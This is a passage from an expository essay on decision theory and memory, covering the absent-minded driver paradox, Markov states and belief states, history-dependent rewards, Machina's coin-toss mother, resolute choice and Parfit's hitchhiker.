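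0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.05

so she loses money. To be sure of a profit, she has to approach only the Mountain travellers, and for that she has to know what they no longer know. She also has to conceal her policy. If Hugh knew that she bought only from people who came by the Mountains, her offer would tell him that his ticket was worth 1, and he would refuse it.

Schwarz concedes a similar point about the scientist. If the bookmaker also offered the duplicate an equivalent second bet, the bookmaker would gain 0.30 from the scientist and lose 0.60 to the duplicate. He says that the scientist's ability to foresee and avoid her own loss matters, and the bookmaker's profit does not. An ideally rational person who cared only about money, he says, would avoid the loss.

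But if Hugh foresees on the road that he will sell the ticket for 0.50, he can avoid the loss by not buying it. The loss is harder to escape if a separate bet replaces the sale. In the city, the bookmaker offers him a ticket that pays 1 if he came by the *Sea*. At a price of 0.50, buying it has the same effect as selling the first ticket, and at 0.49 he would slightly prefer to buy it. The table gives the value of each combination of choices, first by the credences of Hugh on the road and then by those of Hugh in the city.

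| | In the city, he declines the Sea ticket | In the city, he buys the Sea ticket |
|---|---|---|
| On the road, he declines the Mountain ticket | 0 and 0 | −0.49 and +0.01 |
| On the road, he buys the Mountain ticket | +0.10 and −0.40 | −0.39 and −0.39 |

Each Hugh does better by his own estimate if he buys, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had bought. The bets have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each act sensibly reach a result that both dislike. Hedden uses this comparison to answer betting arguments for conditionalization in general. Nobody infers from the Prisoner's Dilemma that one of the prisoners must be irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to treat two stages of one person differently.

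The comparison is good but imperfect, because the prisoners want different things, while both Hughs want Hugh to be richer and disagree only about a fact. The Hugh on the road is better informed, so his figures are the right ones. In the table, the Mountain ticket is a good purchase that earns 0.10, and the whole loss comes from the Sea ticket, a bet that looked fair to Hugh when he knew too little. Many people lose such bets without being irrational. The loss therefore gives Hugh a good reason to want to keep what he knows and, on the road, to choose a rule that preserves it if he can. It doesn't help him decide what to do in the city if he has already lost the information. To use the loss as an argument against the time-slice view, one has to assume that a person's successive states are answerable to one another, which contradicts that view.

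### What present evidence can settle

Hedden and Schwarz can both accept that Hugh's state at the time causes his belief in the city, since Schwarz's rule is about how one state should produce the next. They disagree about whether the evidence in Hugh's state at the time is enough to settle what he ought to believe.

The answer can matter for what an agent ought to do. Suppose a fair coin decided whether Dana would steal the $100 or earn it. If she earned it, someone would replace her memory of the work with a memory of theft. Dana knew about this arrangement, and she stole the money, knowing at the time that she was doing so. Present evidence alone gives her a credence of 1/2 in the theft, which is below the 2/3 at which returning the money becomes worthwhile, so she should keep it. If she may rely on what she knew at the time, she should give it back. The equivalence claim holds on either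 view, because her double would use the same credences. But if the historical view is right, an observer who knew everything about Dana's present state could predict what she would do with the money without knowing whether she was right to do it.

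## The driver who cannot tell which exit he has reached

If the dependence claim is right, a past event that has left no trace in an agent's present state cannot affect what the agent decides. This can lead to worse outcomes even for an agent that doesn't care about history, because the results of an act often depend on what has already happened.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he sets out.

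The driver might have a perfect memory of every junction and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. The "driver" could also be an organisation that has to give the same simple instructions to agents who act at different times.

### What the missing record costs

The driver's state is the same at both exits, so he cannot plan to continue at one and leave at the other. Always leaving gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. But he can leave the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the expected utility of the trip is

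4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is nearly as good, with an expected payoff of 1.25.

Randomising helps the driver only because he can face two choices on the same trip that he cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a result Isbell published in 1957, that in problems without this feature some fixed plan always does at least as well as any random one. The driver may continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but only by chance, so the dependence claim applies to the probability of each decision.

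A driver who remembered the first exit would get 4, which is 8/3 more than the 4/3 this driver can expect. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids, but a piece of string tied to the steering wheel at the first exit could raise his expected payoff by up to 8/3. Even an unreliable record would help. Suppose he puts a note on the dashboard at the first exit and will notice it at the second with probability *r*. If he leaves whenever he sees the note and otherwise continues with probability *p*, his expected payoff is 4p − 3(1 − r)p². When *r* is at least 1/3, he does not need to randomise, and his best plan is to continue unless he sees the note. When r = 1/2, this plan gives him an expected payoff of 2.5.

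### A reason to change the plan on the road

The driver knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, so he learns nothing unexpected by reaching one. Yet reaching it seems to give him a reason to change his plan. Suppose first that he has no means of randomising and has decided always to continue. At an exit, his credence that it is the first is 1/2, so leaving has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing gets him 1. He now wants to leave. But if he would have left at the first exit for the same reason, this must be the first exit, so he should continue, which returns him to the plan he started with.

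The puzzle remains if he can randomise. On 100 trips with p = 2/3, he would reach the first exit 100 times and the second about 67 times. His credence that he is at the first exit should therefore be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he can now choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, its expected utility is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

This is greatest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3, so he prefers 1/3. But a driver who reasons this way at every exit will continue with probability 1/3 at both, which is worth only 1 when judged from the bar. 4/9 is the only probability he would not want to revise in this way, and it is worth about 1.19 from the bar.

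Two plausible principles conflict here. The first is that an agent should keep to a good plan unless its information or preferences change. The second is that it should always maximise expected utility given its current credences.

The driver's wish to change his plan does not arise only from the credence of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an alternative rule, which takes the probability each complete trip had before the drive and divides it equally among the exits on that trip. This rule gives a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and he then prefers to continue with probability 5/12 instead of the probability he planned.

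The alternative rule also exposes an agent to losses. Suppose a fair coin determines whether he will make one stop or two, and all the stops look alike. At any stop, the rule gives him a credence of 1/2 that there is only one, so he will accept a bet that wins him $1.10 if there is one and costs him $1 if there are two. If he gets the same offer at every stop, he either wins $1.10 or loses $2, an average loss of 45 cents. He would refuse the bet if he based his credences on how often he would make each stop.

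### Choosing for one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now has an expected utility of

(3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6

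If he continues and this is the first exit, he can expect (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2 from the rest of the trip. If this is the second, he will get 1. Continuing is therefore worth

(3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent between the two acts, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

The match between the two values is not a coincidence. If the driver's plan is to continue with probability *p*, then continuing rather than leaving gains him 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. His credences in the two exits are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), so the average gain is

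(4 − 3p)/(1 + p) − 3p/(1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the plan's value as calculated at the bar, so the gain is zero at the probability that was best in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any problem of this kind, if an agent's plan is optimal and its credences follow the frequencies, it has no reason to depart from the plan at a single choice. With the alternative credence of 2/3, continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so the driver would not be indifferent.

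Considering one exit at a time does not always lead to the best plan, however. Wei Dai makes this point in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. For example, suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and passing both 2. A driver who always leaves gets 1. If he continued just once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0, so he has no reason to change, even though always continuing would get him 2. In the original problem without randomising, neither fixed plan is stable. A driver who always continues would rather leave, as before, while one who always leaves knows that he is at the first exit and would rather continue. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that the paradox has its full force when the driver cannot randomise, and they see no reason why an account of rational choice should assume that he can.

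The driver's estimate of the trip's value also changes on the road, from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit. Grove and Halpern observed that he would therefore refuse 4/3 to stop, although he would have considered it a fair offer before he left. A commenter on Wei Dai's post explains that the 1.6 estimate double-counts trips past both exits, which pay only once.

Counting twice is right for a bet offered at every exit. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann and colleagues, describes a trip that ends at A with probability 1/2 and at B or C with probability 1/4 each. A passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the trip ends at C. At the start, the ticket is worth only $25. But a passenger who buys one at every intersection has one ticket if the trip ends at A and two if it ends at B or C, for an average profit of $5. The expected gain from buying at the second intersection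 outweighs the expected loss from buying at the first. It is therefore consistent to refuse the ticket at the start and buy it on the road.

### Whether the driver controls his later choice

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein also say they see no compelling reason why a driver cannot reconsider what he will do later. They find it odd for him to treat a change now as a single exception when he may soon face identical circumstances. They imagine that he uses a program to calculate the rational probability of continuing. At each exit, he can accept the result or replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the result is 2/3 and he believes he accepted it at any earlier exit, he will sometimes expect to gain by replacing the program.

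That last belief is doubtful. If the driver is disposed to replace the program whenever he has the chance, he would have done so at the first exit, and the new program would already be running by the second. So if he has the choice, he should be certain that he is at the first exit, and the best probability from there is 2/3, as in the original plan. The gain from 1.6 to 1.8 exists only if the driver thinks he is now doing something he did not do before in the same circumstances. Piccione and Rubinstein make a parallel objection to Aumann and colleagues, whose driver treats his present choice as an exception to his later behaviour.

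In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that problems should be formulated so that nobody faces two indistinguishable choices on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents who share his interests and are equally likely to act first. If both follow the same rule, they continue with probability 2/3. In another stable arrangement, one always exits and the other always continues. The expected payoff is then 2, because half the time the agent who continues acts first and the other then gets them home. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver could never achieve this result, and that nobody would naturally think of himself as two such agents.

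Wei Dai suggests a simpler method, in which the driver remembers or recalculates the plan that was best at the start and carries it out, so he needs no credence about which exit he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule, but they take no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how the driver can justify the plan while he is on the road. Every proposal relies on information he has at both exits, such as the map, his plan and his knowledge that he forgets. As the dependence claim predicts, none can make his choice depend on which exit he has reached.

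### When a summary of the past is enough

Forgetting costs nothing if the agent keeps the right summary. In the simplest case, what it observes now is all the summary it needs. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, defines this condition, the **Markov property**, for a sequence of states S, acts A and rewards R:

P(Rₜ₊₁ = r, Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = p(r, s′ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Once the present state and act are known, earlier events don't help predict the next state and reward. The same holds at every later step, so the earlier past doesn't help predict any of the future from the present state and the acts to come. An agent that wants high future rewards can therefore forget the past without doing worse.

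Szepesvári complains that researchers often call an observation a "state" when it does not have this property. An observation lacks the property if two histories with the same latest observation and act give different probabilities for what comes next. The driver's observation of an exit lacks it, because continuing is certain to lead to another exit the first time and to the motel the second time.

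An agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world can instead keep a **belief state**, its credences in the possible hidden states, like the agent in the row of four squares. Let b(w) be its present credence in hidden state *w*. After it performs act *a* and observes *o*, its new credence in state *w′* is

b′(w′) = σ(o | w′) · Σ_w p(w′ | w, a) · b(w) / c

Here p(w′ | w, a) is the probability that the act takes the world from *w* to *w′*, and σ(o | w′) is the probability of the observation in *w′*. The number *c* makes the new credences add up to 1. The agent can calculate these credences from its last belief state, its latest act and the new observation, without using anything older.

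The belief state can replace the full history for prediction because *c* is also the probability of observing *o* after *a*, and *c* depends on the history only through *b*. The next belief state depends only on *b*, *a* and *o*, so the same argument applies to every later observation. The belief state can also replace the history for choice, as long as rewards depend only on the hidden state and the act, because expected rewards then depend on the history only through *b*. Two agents with different histories but the same belief state will therefore assign the same value to every plan.

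Suppose a second driver, with normal memory, has come through thick fog and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he passed the first exit without seeing it. The fog lifts and he sees an exit. If it is the first and he continues, he will know to leave at the next one. Continuing is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, and leaving is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. He then notices a petrol station, which he would expect to see with probability 0.1 at the first exit and 0.9 at the second. His probability that this is the first exit falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Leaving is now worth about 2.77 and continuing about 1.92, so he leaves. He could now forget both the fog and the petrol station and still make the same choice, as long as he remembered the 0.31.

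The absent-minded driver also has a credence, but he cannot carry it from one exit to the next, so he has to start again from 3/5 at each exit. The fog driver's credence changes with what he has seen, because he starts each update from the credence he reached in the last one.

*The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a LessWrong post, describes the belief state as a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning the smallest summary that keeps everything the observations reveal about the present state of the world. A commenter objected that the agent cannot calculate it without knowing *p* and σ, which it has not observed. The author replied that a designer can build in what is known and treat the rest as part of the hidden state. For example, a Mars rover's software can have Martian gravity built in, but the rover has to measure the wind. Another commenter noted that a belief state need not be small. If the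 world has 20 unknown yes-or-no features, the agent may need a probability for each of about a million combinations.

### Adding a record to the state

If an agent's rewards depend on its history, its present state must include the relevant part of that history, which can be as little as one extra bit. Suppose a courier earns 10 for reaching a client's door if she has already been to the depot, and nothing otherwise. Her location alone does not determine her reward, because she may be at the door with or without having visited the depot. Suppose the state also includes a bit that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when she visits the depot. Her reward at the door is then 10 if the bit is 1 and 0 if it is 0, so it depends only on the present state, and she can plan one step at a time.

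The bit has to be accurate. If she can change it without going to the depot, she can earn a reward based on it by tampering, just as Colin gained from his pill. Each additional yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a general construction that uses the whole history. If *u* is the utility of a complete history, the reward for a step *t* after history *h* is the amount by which that step changes the utility:

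r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

When an agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. But calculating the rewards may require remembering everything that has happened. The courier needs to remember only one bit because nothing else in her past affects *u*.

Without an added record, some goals are impossible to express as rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that Abel and colleagues (2021) treated a goal as a ranking of policies, which are rules for choosing acts. They found rankings that no reward on the agent's latest experience can produce. A small example shows how this can happen. A guard alternates between an east gate and a west gate and turns left or right at each. His employer wants him to turn the same way at both gates and does not care which way that is. Each gate accounts for half of his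 turns, so the average rewards of his four fixed policies are:

| Turn at the east gate | Turn at the west gate | Acceptable? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | (E_left + W_left)/2 |
| Right | Right | Yes | (E_right + W_right)/2 |
| Left | Right | No | (E_left + W_right)/2 |
| Right | Left | No | (E_right + W_left)/2 |

The two acceptable policies have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, since both totals contain all four rewards. The employer therefore cannot choose rewards that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Adding a bit to the state to record the guard's previous turn solves the problem, because the employer can then give a reward of 1 for a turn that matches the bit and 0 for one that does not.

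*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences between histories because defining goals by the behaviour they require can cause problems. In one kind of failure that Abel and colleagues found, an agent could achieve its goal only by experiencing outcomes that cannot occur. These limits do not affect the restated utility, because it takes account of the agent's whole present state and the entire future. They apply to the more ambitious idea that an agent can pursue any goal by valuing each moment according to what it observes then.

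### How often the latest observations are enough

Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015), in *The Elusive Present*, study how often present observations carry everything that links the past to the future. They cite their earlier finding that this is almost never true of a randomly chosen process with some structure. The result covers a mathematical space of possible processes, so it does not directly show how common the exceptions are in nature. It concerns what an observer measures, not the complete state of the world. It is therefore compatible with the dependence claim, which still allows an agent to draw on its memory.

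To measure what the present leaves out, Ara and colleagues use the mutual information between past and future that remains once the present is known:

I(past; future | present)

The "present" here can be one observation or a block of consecutive ones. The remaining information is zero exactly when the block is long enough that, once it is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. Lengthening the block never increases the remaining information.

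In the Golden Mean process, a series of 0s and 1s, a 1 never follows another 1, and after a 0 both digits are equally probable. The latest digit is enough for the best possible prediction. In the Even process, 1s occur only in runs of even length. An observer who sees a 1 cannot tell whether it is the first of a pair, in which case another 1 must follow, or the second, in which case a 0 may follow. The observer can usually work this out from a block of recent digits by counting the 1s since the last 0, but not if the block consists entirely of 1s. With ten digits this happens once in 32 blocks on average, and the probability never reaches zero, however long the block is.

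Ara and colleagues group together all pasts that lead to the same predictions and call each group a causal state. The causal state is the smallest summary that keeps all the information the past contains about the future. The Even process has only two causal states, one for an odd number of 1s since the last 0 and one for an even number. An observer who tracks that single bit can predict the next digit as well as someone who remembers the entire series.

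## A coin toss already made and a rescue already given

The absent-minded driver would have chosen better if he had known what he had already done. Other agents know their past but must decide whether it should count when it doesn't affect what can still happen. The economist Mark Machina gave the best-known example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails, and the coin lands heads.

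Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. He argues that she has those same two options now, so she should toss again. Machina expects her to reply that Benjamin has had his chance, and most parents would probably agree. But the mother's possible futures are the same as they were before the first toss, and only the history is different. If she forgot that toss, she would toss the coin again.

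Her wish to toss a coin already conflicts with expected utility theory. If she assigns a utility of 10 to either child having the treat, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, which is no better than giving Abigail the treat outright. The conflict does not depend on the details of Machina's example. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds that even very weak notions of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

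### The rule behind Benjamin's argument

Benjamin relies on the rule that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this consequentialism, but that word has several other meanings, so "the forward-looking rule" is clearer. The economist Peter Hammond defended the rule in the 1980s, arguing that acts matter for their consequences, so how a decision is divided into stages should make no difference.

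According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the 2026 LessWrong post that defends dropping the axiom, Hammond also showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it obeys the forward-looking rule and always carries out its own plans. An agent that obeys the rule but violates independence will therefore sometimes abandon a plan, and other people can make money from this.

Suppose Carl has the preferences of the Allais paradox. An urn holds 33 yellow balls, 1 red and 66 green. He prefers a ticket that pays $27,000 if the ball drawn is yellow to one that pays $24,000 if it is red or yellow, but once he knows the ball is not green, he prefers the certain $24,000. He starts with the "red or yellow" ticket and pays $10 to exchange it for the "yellow" one. Someone draws a ball and announces that it is not green, so Carl pays another $10 to change back. He now has his original ticket and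 $20 less. If the ball had been green, both tickets would have been worthless and he would have lost $10. Either way, he would have done better to keep his original ticket.

Machina rejects the forward-looking rule. He argues that when someone has borne a risk that did not materialise, they have consumed the risk, but it is still relevant. In the same way, someone who had soup for lunch may not want soup for dinner, although lunch is over. On this view, Carl should keep the yellow ticket after the announcement, because he is still someone who ran a 66% risk of drawing green.

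A drawback of this reply, as Wakker (1997) points out in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, is that such an agent's choice now depends on everything that might have happened to it but didn't. Machina suggests that the agent can ignore possibilities from long ago once their influence has faded. Wakker argues that the choice also depends on what the agent *would have done* in those other cases.

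In one of Wakker's examples, after a coin toss, the agent can take $40 or accept an even chance of $100 or nothing, whichever way the coin lands. The agent weights probabilities in the way psychologists have found typical, which makes certainty especially attractive. The table gives the value of each complete plan, calculated before the toss.

| | On tails, would take $40 | On tails, would gamble |
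|---|---|---|
| On heads, takes $40 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| On heads, gambles | 23.9 | 24.2 |

After heads, the agent should take the $40 if it would have taken it on tails, and gamble if it would have gambled on tails. Knowing everything that has happened and everything that can still happen therefore doesn't settle the choice. Wakker describes this as one of the drawbacks of giving up expected utility, and accepts that readers may prefer to see it as an argument against Machina's approach. The example doesn't contradict the dependence claim, because what the agent would have done on tails is a fact about its dispositions, which are part of its present state.

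### Carrying out a plan because it was the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different way to avoid Carl's losses. A **resolute** agent chooses the best plan at the start and then follows it because it chose it, without evaluating its options again. If Carl is resolute, he buys the yellow ticket and declines to change back. A **sophisticated** agent predicts what it will want later and takes this into account when choosing. A sophisticated Carl foresees that he would pay to change back, so he never buys the yellow ticket. Neither loses money to the dealer, although both have preferences that violate independence.

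McClennen objects that sophistication can be wasteful. According to the summary of *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his 1990 book, a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay an outsider for something it could have done better itself. Carl might pay a lawyer $100 to lock the yellow ticket away until after the draw. A resolute Carl would leave the ticket in his pocket and be $100 richer whichever ball came out.

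The case for resoluteness is weaker after the announcement. Carl then has to choose between a certain $24,000 and a gamble that he likes less. Someone with the same tastes who walked in at that moment would take the money, but Carl turns it down because of 66 green balls that can no longer affect him. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to keeping any commitment that has become burdensome, and argues that an agent can take more risk in one branch if another branch contains a safety net. That is a good reason to plan differently before the draw, but it gives Carl little reason to keep gambling once he knows that the branch with the safety net did not happen.

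McClennen seems to have recognised that commitment alone is not enough. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he holds that an agent should be able to defend a plan both when making it and when acting on it. The defence is that planning saves resources the agent values at both times. Carl can say this about the lawyer's fee. The mother has a more definite defence, because her plan affected her children as well as herself.

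### What the first toss gave the children

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that a chance of getting something can be a benefit in itself, and that a 50% chance is often worth more than half as much as the thing. This explains why the mother tosses a coin, since two 50% chances are then worth more together than one certainty. It also explains why she should assign the sides of the coin before she looks at it, because once she has seen the result, she can no longer use the coin to give each child a chance.

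It also gives her an answer to Benjamin. If she tosses again after heads but would have given him the treat immediately after tails, his overall chance was 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4 and Abigail's was 1/4, so the second toss would make the first one unfair. Benjamin could propose instead that either loser may ask for one more toss. Each child's chance would then be 1/2 again, and the calculation would no longer count against him. But the loser of the second toss could use the same argument to ask for a third, and the mother would never hand over the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, which they think is compatible with their own: once the coin has landed heads, the treat belongs to Abigail and Benjamin no longer has a claim to it. This explanation also covers Benjamin's revised proposal.

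They also consider a harder case, in which keeping to the result does less good. A decision-maker can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, but the toss uses up a small part of the good. Before the toss, sharing out the chances may be worth that small loss. Afterwards, however the coin lands, she could do slightly more good by ignoring it and giving the whole amount to the person left out of the toss. If she foresees that she will do this, there is no point in tossing the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think that conclusion is too pessimistic, because people use coins to treat each other fairly all the time. In their view, ignoring the result would destroy the benefit of the toss, so she has a reason to respect the result even when she reconsiders her options.

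"Destroy" may be too strong. If the mother discovers after the toss that Abigail is allergic to the treat and gives it to Benjamin, Abigail still had a 50% chance. But if the mother would have ignored the coin whenever it suited her, neither child had a 50% chance. In *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, Segal reports a similar doubt from the economist John Harsanyi, who warned people who use coins not to fool themselves, since they do not have to follow the coin. Harsanyi also objected that, with or without a toss, one person ends up with everything and the other with nothing. That is correct, but the objection assumes that only outcomes matter. His warning is more useful, because it means that the toss was fair to Benjamin only if his mother would have given him the treat on tails, which nobody can check afterwards.

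If past chances count, it is also unclear which ones do. In *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, Walden discusses whether rescuers who cannot reach everyone should save the larger of two groups or toss a coin. He argues that chance already helped determine who is in which group, and that any fairness-based reason to toss a coin is equally a reason to treat that earlier chance as a lottery. A mother who accepted this might give Abigail the treat without a toss because Abigail happened to be standing nearer. Benjamin could fairly object that nobody had told him it mattered where he stood. The mother's announcement before the toss may therefore matter as much as the toss itself.

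Bradley and Stefánsson defend sticking to a plan only in some cases. They contrast the mother with someone who dislikes bets with unknown chances. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Before the draw, a bet on red has a known chance of 1/3. If the person then learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of red could be anything from 1/3 to 1, so the bet no longer has the known chance that made it attractive. The original plan has left no lasting benefit, and someone who kept to it would be ignoring what they had learned. Carl's case is more like this one than like the mother's, since nobody gained anything from the risk he ran.

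### A treat won in a fair draw

A simpler way to defend the mother is to describe the outcomes more fully, as the commenters on kilobug's post did in reply to a supposed violation of independence. "Abigail has the treat" is one outcome, and "Abigail has the treat after winning a fair draw" is another. If the mother assigns 10 to the first and 12 to the second, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. After heads, she can still get 12 by giving Abigail the treat. If she assigns 9 to a treat that someone receives after she has set a fair result aside, tossing again is worth only 9. She maximises expected utility throughout and has no reason to change her plan.

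With this description, the mother is an ordinary agent who cares about history, and the equivalence claim applies to her as it did to Dana. Her double doesn't care whether the draw was fair, but it wants Abigail to have the treat whenever it has a memory of a coin landing heads under the right conditions, so it would give the treat to Abigail too. The forward-looking rule also holds, because "giving the treat to the winner" is something the mother can still do, although this description of a future act refers to the past. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the rule as at least formally satisfied, but allow that this may violate the philosophical idea behind it.

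Economists disagree about whether this is an improvement. *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* (1989) collects replies by Sobel, LaValle and Kelsey. LaValle suspects that most temptations to violate independence come from badly defined outcomes, and he recommends that the definitions include things such as the regret a person expects to feel. He adds that without independence, an agent could not stop its analysis at a convenient point and would need a complete view of everything relevant in the future of the universe. Wakker sympathises with LaValle but mentions Machina's objection that outcomes defined this way become too complicated to use.

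In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a deeper worry, much like kilobug's, that the axioms rule nothing out if people may redescribe outcomes whenever they like. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences appear circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences are no longer circular.

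Broome's solution limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother's distinction passes this test because it is reasonable to care whether a child was treated fairly. Maurice's passes only if turning down the mountains really is cowardly, or if there is another good reason to mind having turned them down. Someone who claimed that a treat tastes better after a toss with a silver coin would need to explain why the coin mattered.

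This limit gives the axioms some content again, but an observer can no longer apply them from choices alone and must first judge which preferences are reasonable. That is awkward for the sceptic on LessWrong, whose best defence was that preferences are just patterns of choice. Someone with that view cannot distinguish the mother's reason from the silver coin, so they must accept every redescription or reject them all. If they accept them all, caring about history is always consistent with the axioms, but if they reject them all, a mother who uses a coin to be fair is irrational by the axioms.

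### A rescue that costs $100

The mother's choice affects other people who were part of the history, a complication that the next case removes as far as possible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that his car breaks down in a desert at night and that the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He promises the stranger a reward for taking him home, but he cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that paying will do him no good once he is home. He therefore cannot make the promise sincerely, and the stranger leaves him there.

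In later discussions, the price is usually $100 and the driver is an excellent judge of character who rescues the hitchhiker only if she predicts that he will pay. He will never see her again, and nobody else will know whether he paid. Once he is in town, the rescue is over and paying makes him $100 poorer. An agent that weighs only consequences from then on, and cares only about its own life and money, will not pay. The driver predicts this and leaves it to die. An agent that follows the policy that was best in advance pays the $100 and lives.

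The driver doesn't need to be infallible. If she predicts correctly with probability *q*, and the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000, the two policies have these expected values:

pay: q × (1,000,000 − 100)

do not pay: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

Paying is the better policy whenever *q* exceeds about 0.500025. A driver who is hardly better than a coin at judging character is enough.

The objection to the forward-looking agent is therefore that it predictably does worse by its own standards. Defenders answer that it is unlucky rather than irrational, because the driver rewards people for a disposition to act irrationally later. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) discusses this exchange for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with a million dollars only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. Yudkowsky says all decision theories agree that if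 the agent could make an irrevocable resolution before the prediction, it should resolve to leave the $1,000. Likewise, a forward-looking hitchhiker in the desert would gladly swallow a pill that made him pay. He objects to paying only after his character has influenced the driver, when paying can no longer help him. That is a strange position for a theory of rational choice, but it isn't contradictory, because an act and a disposition to perform it can have different consequences.

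The policy-follower faces the opposite objection. Once he is in town, he knows that he is safe and that keeping the $100 cannot change this. If he pays, he gives up money he wants and gets nothing for it. He can reply that he would not be in town if he were the kind of person who kept the money. That is true, and it explains why he is glad to have the disposition to pay, but it doesn't show that paying now will do any good.

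*Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection harder to dismiss. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On one result it asks the agent for $100, and on the other it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid. The agent learns of the game only after it has lost the toss. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an agent that follows the best advance policy pays here too, even though, unlike the hitchhiker, it has received nothing in return and never will.

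McClennen's resolute agent need not go this far. It carries out plans it has adopted, and the person facing Omega had no chance to adopt one. If McClennen's requirement is that the agent can defend the plan at both times, the hitchhiker might meet it, because in town he still values being alive. The person facing Omega can only point to money they would have received in a situation they know did not occur. *On The Independence Axiom* takes a more favourable view of such policies. It cites the LessWrong community's work on "updateless" decision theory, in which agents keep to the policy that was best before they learned anything, as separate support for the idea that the most stable agents may violate the independence axiom. That work does support the idea for agents that can choose their own design in advance, but the support is weaker for a person who learns about the game after losing it.

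A hitchhiker who cares about history has no such difficulty. If repaying someone who saved his life is worth more than $100 to him, he will pay once he reaches town. The driver predicts this and rescues him. He maximises expected utility at every moment and needs no special theory of plans. He would also pay a driver who rescued everyone without making predictions, whereas the selfish policy-follower would have no reason to, because paying would not have affected the rescue.

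The sceptic can answer that the grateful man's double, who simply likes giving $100 to people he remembers rescuing him, would also survive, as the equivalence claim guarantees. But when people speak of not caring about the past, they usually have in mind an agent who wants things such as money and safety, and that agent dies in the desert.

### Effort already spent

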